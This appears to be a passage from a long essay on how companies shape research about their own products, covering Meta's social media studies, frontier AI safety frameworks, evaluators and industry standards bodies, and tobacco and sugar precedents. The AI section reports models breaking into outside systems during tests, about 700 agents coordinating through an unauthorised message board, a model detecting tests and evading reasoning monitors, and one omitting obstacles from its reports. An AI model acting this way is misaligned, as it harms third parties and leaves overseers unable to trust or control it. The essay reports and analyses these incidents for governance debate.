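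The definition of a tie is broad. A Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about Facebook, and one author's old collaboration is enough to include a paper with many authors. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the editors. Other scientists can't easily check the count, because the researchers withheld their data to avoid identifying individuals. The researchers disclose their own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 on which one of them was senior staff but received none of the money.

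The study also sorted the papers into five topics. Papers on how users share misinformation had more industry ties than average, and papers on how platforms behave had fewer. This pattern is consistent with distraction research, because research that blames users for spreading false headlines suits platforms better than research on the software that promotes them. Papers on mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits, had about the average share of ties.

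The pattern doesn't show whether companies drew scientists towards convenient topics or backed scientists who were already working on them, as in Holman and Bruner's model. The researchers also didn't test whether papers with industry ties reached more favourable results than independent papers on the same question. The 49 per cent figure measures how common the ties are, not how many findings are wrong. Turner's team could measure bias in antidepressant research because the FDA had a file on every trial, but no outsider has such a file on Meta's experiments.

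### The 2020 election experiments

In Meta's most ambitious collaboration with universities, researchers studied whether Facebook and Instagram affected voters' attitudes during the 2020 American presidential election. The project had more safeguards than most company-funded research. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their analyses in advance, and had the final say over the content of their papers. An outside observer, Michael Wagner, followed the work and reported on it.

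In one experiment, consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change significantly. The result suited Meta, which critics had long accused of dividing the country with its algorithm.

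In another experiment, the researchers asked people to stop using the platforms for several weeks before the vote. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. If Facebook had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.015), which is below the usual 0.05 limit for significance. But the researchers were testing many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, above the limit.

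The correction is good practice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that Meta was less strict when it looked for benefits. Meta accepted anything below 0.1 in one of its published studies of well-being, and used the conventional limit without the correction in its studies of turnout. By those standards, the Trump result would have been evidence that Facebook changed votes. They add that experiments lasting weeks or months may miss harm that builds up over years, and that a person who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it.

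Wagner called the project's arrangement with Meta "independence by permission". Every experiment needed Meta's approval. The two academics who led the project already had ties to the company, and they could recruit only people who had worked with it through Social Science One.

The most serious dispute is about changes Meta made to the feed while the experiments were running. It introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, and a later analysis found that they had reduced how much of this content users saw. The papers did not disclose the measures or their effects, so the editors and reviewers could not take them into account.

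This matters most for the experiment with the chronological feed. Meta assigned users to the two feeds at random, so the comparison is still valid for those months. But the comparison group was using an algorithm that Meta had temporarily cleaned up, so the experiment can't show the effects of the usual one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. The analogy is a little unfair, because Meta had good reason to act before a tense election whether or not anyone was studying it. But the academics controlled only the analysis, not the product, which Meta could change during the study.

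Meta's current project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, has a similar gap. Like some medical journals, it uses registered reports, which should prevent the research teams from hiding unfavorable results. But the four university teams get data on teenagers without the content they saw, so the teams could not repeat Meta's own study of eating-disorder posts.

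### An auditor and a promised foundation

The Oakland settlement will change the product more than any of this research has. Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day, block them from most features between midnight and 6 am, and hide like counts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). About $12 billion of the $17 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether rivals accept similar terms. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, said the settlement "addresses but does not solve" the problems.

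*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the settlement also requires the states and Meta to jointly choose an independent auditor, who can examine Meta's raw data and internal documents and report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

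The public will learn less, because the full reports will apparently stay confidential and Meta can leave anything it considers proprietary out of the published summaries. The auditor must also use some of Meta's own definitions. For example, "harmful experiences" are those that violate Meta's existing rules. The audits may end after five years.

Meta (2026) says the agreement will also set up an independent research foundation, and that Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, found no such obligation in the settlement. If the foundation opens, its researchers will have to account for possible differences between teenagers who agree to share their data and those who refuse.

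## Frontier AI companies: safety research and voluntary commitments

Meta is also one of the few companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Others include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Like social media platforms, these companies hold most of the evidence about the dangers of their own products, but they often warn the public about them and publish a lot of research on how their models misbehave. Most of this work began before any law required it.

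### Safety frameworks and the laws behind them

A safety framework is a company's written policy on what it will do if a new model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that every major developer now publishes a framework naming the abilities that would stop a launch. With each model, developers also publish a system card, which Gadinis compares to the leaflet in a packet of medicine.

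California has made it a little harder for AI companies to rewrite their own safety policies at will. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as imposing similar duties. A company in California can still weaken its framework without penalty, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

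Internal reviews have sometimes led companies to turn down business. Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and widened access in July, after the federal government agreed. Companies that wanted only to appear safe would be unlikely to give up these sales. Gadinis thinks well of these internal systems but says that "nobody independent checks that the process happened."

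### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they break into computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports.

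The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The White House added deadlines on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

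Responsible Care ran for about 15 years before it required outside audits, so the AI companies are moving quickly by comparison. The accord's auditors also have a larger task, because they are supposed to judge whether the controls work and not just whether a company has procedures. But each AI company will hire its own auditor, and must do so a month before its standards are due. Those standards are internal, so they could differ across all six companies.

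Companies also continue to sign looser pledges. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others helped draw up ten values for "human-centred AI" in December 2026, after a summit held by King Charles, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

### A standards body modelled on finance

Some of the companies also want a joint body to write common standards. In June 2026 Google's president of global affairs proposed an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). By September OpenAI was working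 on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

FINRA gets its power from the law. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that every American brokerage firm must belong to it and that the SEC can approve, change or reject its rules. FINRA can fine a member or permanently ban it from trading, and most of its directors must come from outside the industry. Because Congress set up this system, rival firms can agree on standards without breaking competition law. This structure avoids the main problems that Lenox found in trade associations, since members can't resign to escape punishment and free riders can't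 stay outside.

The AI companies' version would start without this legal backing. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own by early 2027, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

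Thomas wants Congress to give such powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major developer except xAI had joined by April 2026. One difficulty is that an AI body might have a dozen members, each rich enough to resist it, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000. Thomas therefore recommends strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

Gadinis worries more about the supervisor. After a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the President, who could use an AI regulator to favour some companies or punish others. Gadinis prefers the model used for international accounting standards. A club of accountants wrote those standards until 2001, when the standards board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but can't write its rules.

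### Findings against themselves

AI companies do publish results that embarrass them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

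Although the set-up was faulty, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned (at odds with what their developers intended), because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, also includes unwelcome findings. Extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) show that the model gave more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings weaken confidence in OpenAI's other safety results, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it. OpenAI also found that the model more often failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. It released the model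 anyway, with new instructions in its coding tool that substantially reduced these omissions.

Cigarette companies kept similar findings in their files for decades. But outsiders can't tell from the AI companies' disclosures how much they leave out. Outsiders might have discovered the break-ins without Anthropic's help, and California now requires reports of serious incidents. The AI companies also decide which tests to run and which results to describe, and no agency keeps records of AI tests like those the FDA has on antidepressant trials.

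Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have escaped from tests. Meta and Google confirmed their models' break-ins in 2026, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Lawsuits could make companies less candid. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit may well be justified, and it gives companies a reason to be careful, but it may also lead their lawyers to discourage research that could produce evidence against them, as cigarette companies' lawyers did.

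### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have also begun to test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general way to defeat its safeguards and published the result.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had more inside access to the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

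In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company equipment and access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to read the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The two companies have kept different rights over what evaluators publish.

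| Company and evaluators | Access | Company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Anthropic: other evaluators | Less than METR's | Evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

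Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

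Michael Wagner described Meta's election research as "independence by permission", and the phrase also fits these arrangements. An evaluator that needs a company's permission may soften its findings to keep its access.

### A speed-up just below two

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could make dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared for them. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible" the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of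 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the figure was. In November, METR said publicly that the report had understated the acceleration.

METR also published its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

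That reason may be sincere, because a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. Withholding it would also protect a valuable trade secret, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more. METR had reported few such problems in the spring. The redactions may have grown because the new subject was more closely related to Anthropic's advantage over its rivals.

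The episode is therefore evidence for both sides. Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than its private one, and the public still can't see most of the key evidence. But an outsider read the private version and contradicted the company in public, which no outsider could have done at Exxon or the tobacco companies. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and did not say that METR had influenced the decision.

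### Promises under competition

Thomas wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models. The company explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets it relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

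These changes are understandable, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors while its rivals build the same thing. But if each company's safeguards depend on what the others do, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. Chemical companies had a milder form of this problem, since a careless company could hurt its rivals' reputations but rarely put them out of business.

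In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

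Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and excludes any benefit from better security or alignment, which the delay was meant to improve. Still, readers who took the announcement as a six-week pause in AI progress would have greatly overestimated its effect.

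Some employees have left because they thought their companies were doing too little about safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

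Two resignations can't show what most staff think. Robinson's resignation deserves more weight than most because he knew what went into the reports that outsiders use to judge the company.

### What company research leaves out

Even honest research can miss a danger if nobody chooses to study it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They identified three topics that had few or no papers and that the companies had little commercial reason to take up later: building deliberately misaligned models to study, designing systems that are safe from the start, and understanding how large numbers of AI agents behave together.

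The first prediction was too pessimistic. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and challenged teams of colleagues to discover it. The third prediction looks more accurate. METR investigated OpenAI's July break-in and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

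*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety and examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. The study found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

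Both studies counted published papers, so they would miss work that companies kept private, sometimes for good security reasons. They also can't show that anyone avoided a topic on purpose. But the 2026 trials over social media centred on addictive features, and a company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason not to look for such features in its own product.

### Which industry does AI resemble?

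Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. They draw eight lessons from these industries for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

AI still lacks several safeguards that other high-stakes industries have. American nuclear utilities submit to inspections backed by a regulator, and airlines share safety data with the regulator and one another. No law makes AI companies pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners must. Thomas adds that an AI company would be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits deters it less than it should.

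Researchers in Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Pittsburgh examined 100 news stories published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 examples of companies bending policy to their interests. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens the techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The most common techniques included promoting the idea that regulation stifles innovation and interpreting existing laws in contentious ways. Others included hiring former officials and retaliating against critics.

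Most large industries lobby in these ways, including some with good safety records, so the study can't show whether the companies' safety research is sound. News coverage of summits and negotiations will also include more about lobbying than a typical week's news. The study is better evidence about how far to trust the companies when they help write their own rules.

Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous and called for more research, whereas AI executives say that theirs might one day wipe out civilisation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads the journalism team at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, regards these warnings as a trick. He argues that they draw politicians' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and imply that only the companies can control what they have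 made. He notes that Musk called for a moratorium on new models in 2023 and then did not observe it.

The decline in company research on bias is consistent with this argument. But Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents showing that executives planned it, and suggests they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it. He also wrote in April 2026 that the warnings relied more on science fiction films than on facts. Within six months, four companies had reported models breaking into real computer systems during tests. These incidents are far from extinction but are a step towards the loss of control the companies had warned about, so the warnings could be true even if they are also convenient for the companies.

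A writer's choice of comparison doesn't reliably predict their views on policy. City Journal, a conservative American magazine, argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures. It quotes a writer alarmed by the railways in 1881 to show that new technologies always cause such fears. Congress began regulating the railways six years later. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that also give civil society and the people affected by AI a say.

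A commentary published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, called Hassabis's standards body "obviously self-serving" but said the body could still benefit the public if it addressed the companies' wider behaviour. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation. According to Thomas, 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

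## Studies that compare industries

People who liken AI to tobacco or aviation usually have a few famous cases in mind, but some researchers have compared industries more systematically. They have catalogued how companies influence science, modeled how company money affects a scientific field, and looked for the conditions under which companies keep their promises.

### Nineteen strategies in eight industries

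The most detailed catalogue of how companies influence science and governments' use of it is *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), by tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath. It draws on 68 publications and builds on a 2010 comparison by White and Bero of tobacco, medicines, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) and the industries whose dust causes silicosis, a lung disease. White and Bero worked mostly from documents released through lawsuits, and sorted companies' behaviour into six types: funding research, publishing it, suppressing it, disseminating it, distorting public debate and setting standards for evidence.

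Legg and colleagues started with those six types and expanded them into 19 strategies as they read. They then noted which strategies the publications described in each of eight sectors.

| Sector | Strategies found, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 19 |
| Chemicals and manufacturing | 18 |
| Fossil fuels | 17 |
| Medicines and medical technology | 16 |
| Food and drink | 15 |
| Alcohol | 12 |
| Mining and other extraction | 12 |
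| Gambling | 10 |

These counts show only that someone had documented a strategy somewhere in the sector, not how many companies used it. Some strategies are also broad. For example, all eight sectors "fund and undertake 'safe' research", which could describe anything from a deliberate diversion to a cautious choice of topic.

Other methods on the list are plainly dishonest. When its research on nicotine addiction in rats was not going as it wanted, Philip Morris told the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never publish. Six journals published the results of one trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal under different authors' names, so readers could have mistaken it for six trials.

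Some industry methods are harder to judge. Studies found that second-hand smoke raised non-smokers' risk of lung cancer by about 20 per cent. Tobacco companies then campaigned for a rule that regulators should disregard any danger that less than doubled a person's risk. Scientists have reason to be careful with small effects, because a flaw in a study can easily produce them. But the rule would have excluded second-hand smoke no matter how many good studies found the danger.

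Companies' re-analysis of other people's data is also on the list. Consultants for the beryllium industry re-analysed a study that had linked the metal, which is used in weapons, to lung cancer. They changed some settings, and the link was no longer statistically significant. The Health Effects Institute also re-analysed data that companies had demanded, from the Six Cities Study, but its work made the study more credible. The difference was who controlled the work and whether they had to publish whatever they found.

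Even self-interested criticism can improve science. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes how tobacco companies attacked an EPA report that classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. Some of their objections were valid, and the EPA improved the report in response. But the companies sent so many comments that they probably also delayed it.

### Why the same methods recur

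Similar incentives are part of the explanation. Michaels (2020) argues in *Science for Sale* that executives have to deliver financial returns, so their instinct is to deny an allegation, defend the product and attack the science. The temptation is greatest when a company can't fix the problem and stay profitable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asbestos companies, which were among the first to learn that their product damaged the lungs, because their own workers fell ill. The companies had no safe version to sell, and they kept quiet.

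Incentives explain why companies in different industries would want to create doubt, and shared advisers help to explain why they so often used the same methods. Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm behind the tobacco companies' research committee, later worked for the chemical industry on dioxin, a toxic by-product. The firm trained scientists to give the industry's view and arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months.

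The tobacco companies also took ideas from the chemical industry, adapting their rules for judging evidence from guidelines by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body that ran Responsible Care. Philip Morris was also the main force behind a law that lets outsiders challenge the science that American government agencies use. In the law's first five years, chemical, food and fossil fuel companies used it to contest research that threatened them.

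Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, found an even earlier link. American sugar producers set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, with Robert Hockett as its first scientific director. In 1954 the new tobacco committee hired him as its associate scientific director. Kearns and colleagues suggest that he could then have taught the tobacco companies what the sugar industry had learned. That is plausible, but the hiring doesn't prove that he did. The committee already had Hill & Knowlton's advice, and his experience would have been useful even to an honest research programme.

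Some consultants now specialise in defending products. The Center for Public Integrity's *Science for Sale* investigated Gradient, a scientific consulting firm whose clients' products have included asbestos, lead and arsenic. The journalists analysed 149 articles and letters by the firm's most prolific senior scientists, who concluded in 98 per cent of them that the substance was harmless at the levels people usually encounter.

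Many chemicals are harmless at those levels, so a high figure is not damning by itself. But Gradient's scientists have questioned research showing that tiny amounts of lead harm children, and a government panel concluded in 2012 that there was no reliable evidence of a safe level. The firm's scientists declined to be interviewed, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Gradient says on its website that it applies "sound science".

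### How honest scientists can produce a biased field

Bero reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods, which agrees with the Cochrane review of drug trials. Industrial selection, which Holman and Bruner illustrate with a medical disaster, may help explain why sponsored studies still so often favor the sponsor.

In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that drugs might prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. He warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeat worse, and his team judged them by whether patients lived. Joel Morganroth and some other cardiologists judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, a test that took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the cardiologists who used the quicker test. With that money they published more, wrote textbooks and advised the FDA, and the quicker test became standard even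 among scientists without company funding.

In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before he took the companies' money, and several company-funded scientists helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies did not need to corrupt anyone, because they stopped funding scientists whose work became inconvenient. Robert Winkle, an early enthusiast, lost his contracts after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

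An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a product is harmful. Five studies use a method that detects the harm 80 per cent of the time, and five use a method that detects it 20 per cent of the time. On average, half of the ten studies will find harm:

share finding harm = (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 50%

A company then pays the scientists who use the weaker method to do three times as many studies:

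share finding harm = (5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 35%

Nobody has changed a method or hidden a result, but a field that was evenly divided now leans towards calling the product safe.

Public money can make this better or worse. Suppose a government agency pays for ten more studies. If it gives them all to the most productive scientists, they will go to the group the company has been funding. If it ignores company-funded work when judging productivity, the two groups will look equal and get five studies each.

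| Situation | Studies using the stronger method | Studies using the weaker method | Average share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's funding | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| After the company's funding | 5 | 15 | 35% |
| Agency then rewards total output | 5 | 25 | 30% |
| Agency instead ignores company-funded work | 10 | 20 | 40% |

Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in a computer simulation of 20 scientists deciding whether a drug was better than no treatment, when it was actually slightly worse. Each scientist's method made the drug look somewhat better or worse than it was, and a company funded only those whose methods made it look better. Newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive scientists, so the scientists the company funded also trained more of the next generation.

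The more the company spent, the less often the scientists settled on the right answer. Its spending had no such effect when the scientists all used the same methods, because the company then had nothing to choose between. A public funder made the bias worse if it rewarded total output, and reduced it considerably if it ignored company-funded work.

This result bears on a popular remedy, which is to make companies pay for research through an independent body. Legg and colleagues favour this approach, and Italy, California and Thailand have used it, with levies on the drug, tobacco and alcohol industries. An independent body stops companies from choosing their scientists, but it may still choose the same ones if it rewards past output without considering who paid for it.

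Readers can remove some of the bias by comparing only studies that used the same method, because company funding does not change how often each method detects harm. They still have to decide which method is better. The harm is real in the invented example, but in practice a company may be right that the more sensitive method raises false alarms.

### Misleading people with true findings

A company can also mislead people without funding any research, by promoting independent studies that happen to suit it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this "selective sharing". In 1954 the tobacco committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest.

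Selective sharing works because honest studies of a difficult question don't all agree. Suppose five studies find a product harmful and five find it safe, and a politician has read one of each. A lobbyist then sends her all five studies that found it safe. She now has six reports of safety and one of harm, counting one study twice. If she had read all ten studies first, she would have ten reports of safety and five of harm, which is still misleading but less so.

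Weatherall and colleagues modelled how selective reporting can mislead policy makers. In their model, scientists compared two options, one slightly better than the other, and learned from the results they shared. Policy makers, who initially doubted the better option, heard from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passed on only results that favoured the worse one. In many runs, the scientists reached the right answer while the policy makers became almost certain of the wrong one. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

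The model also included companies that fund their own studies and publish only the favourable ones. In many cases this tactic worked less well than selective sharing, although it interferes more directly with science. Journalists can accidentally cause the same problem by giving both sides equal space to be fair.

The policy makers in the model take every result at face value, no matter who sends it. A real official who knows that a lobbyist picks the studies can discount them. Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows what selective sharing could do, and they rely on historical documents for evidence that tobacco companies did it.

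Distraction research also misleads with true findings. Coca-Cola has funded research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most harm from products depends on both the design and the user, so a company can usually find sound research to fund on how users contribute to the harm. Carmakers, for instance, resisted safety rules by blaming drivers and pedestrians.

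The sugar industry took the same approach to remedies. By 1950 its foundation knew that sugar contributed to tooth decay, and in its annual report it gave its aim as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". From 1967 it helped chocolate and sweet makers fund research on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay.

The US government's dental research institute was then planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. In October 1969 the sugar foundation held its own expert panel, and eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee took part. The ninth was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had singled out sucrose, or table sugar, as especially harmful.

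The foundation then sent the institute a report on research priorities. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and found that 78 per cent of the report appeared in the call. The call left out a standard test for ranking foods by how much they damage teeth, and such a test could have hurt sugar sales. In 1978 American officials proposed limits on advertising to children for foods that damage teeth, and the proposal failed partly because there was no standard test.

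The institute may not have needed much persuading. A month before the panel met, its scientific director had told a sugar industry symposium that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". The foundation's report may have partly repeated the institute's own ideas. Some of the research was also useful. The enzyme failed in human trials, but fluoride treatments and dental sealants, also in the foundation's report, did well.

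### When companies keep their promises

Comparative evidence on self-regulation is more limited. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when sites that had promised to police themselves would do so.

Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had a history of breaking the rules. The second finding is discouraging for schemes such as Responsible Care, which attracted companies that polluted more than was typical for their size and sector. The first supports the view that American nuclear utilities took their inspection body seriously partly because a federal regulator backed it.

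Short and Toffel also found that sites kept their promises more often if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Threats may weaken managers' own wish to do the right thing, or the sites that volunteered without a threat may already have intended to comply. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for cases in which private groups had restrained a dangerous technology with little government involvement, and found that such cases were rare. Of 20 leads, six were similar enough to AI and well enough documented to study. Loke did the survey during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.

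Scientists, not companies, led the two most successful efforts at self-regulation. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others worked to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different sources.

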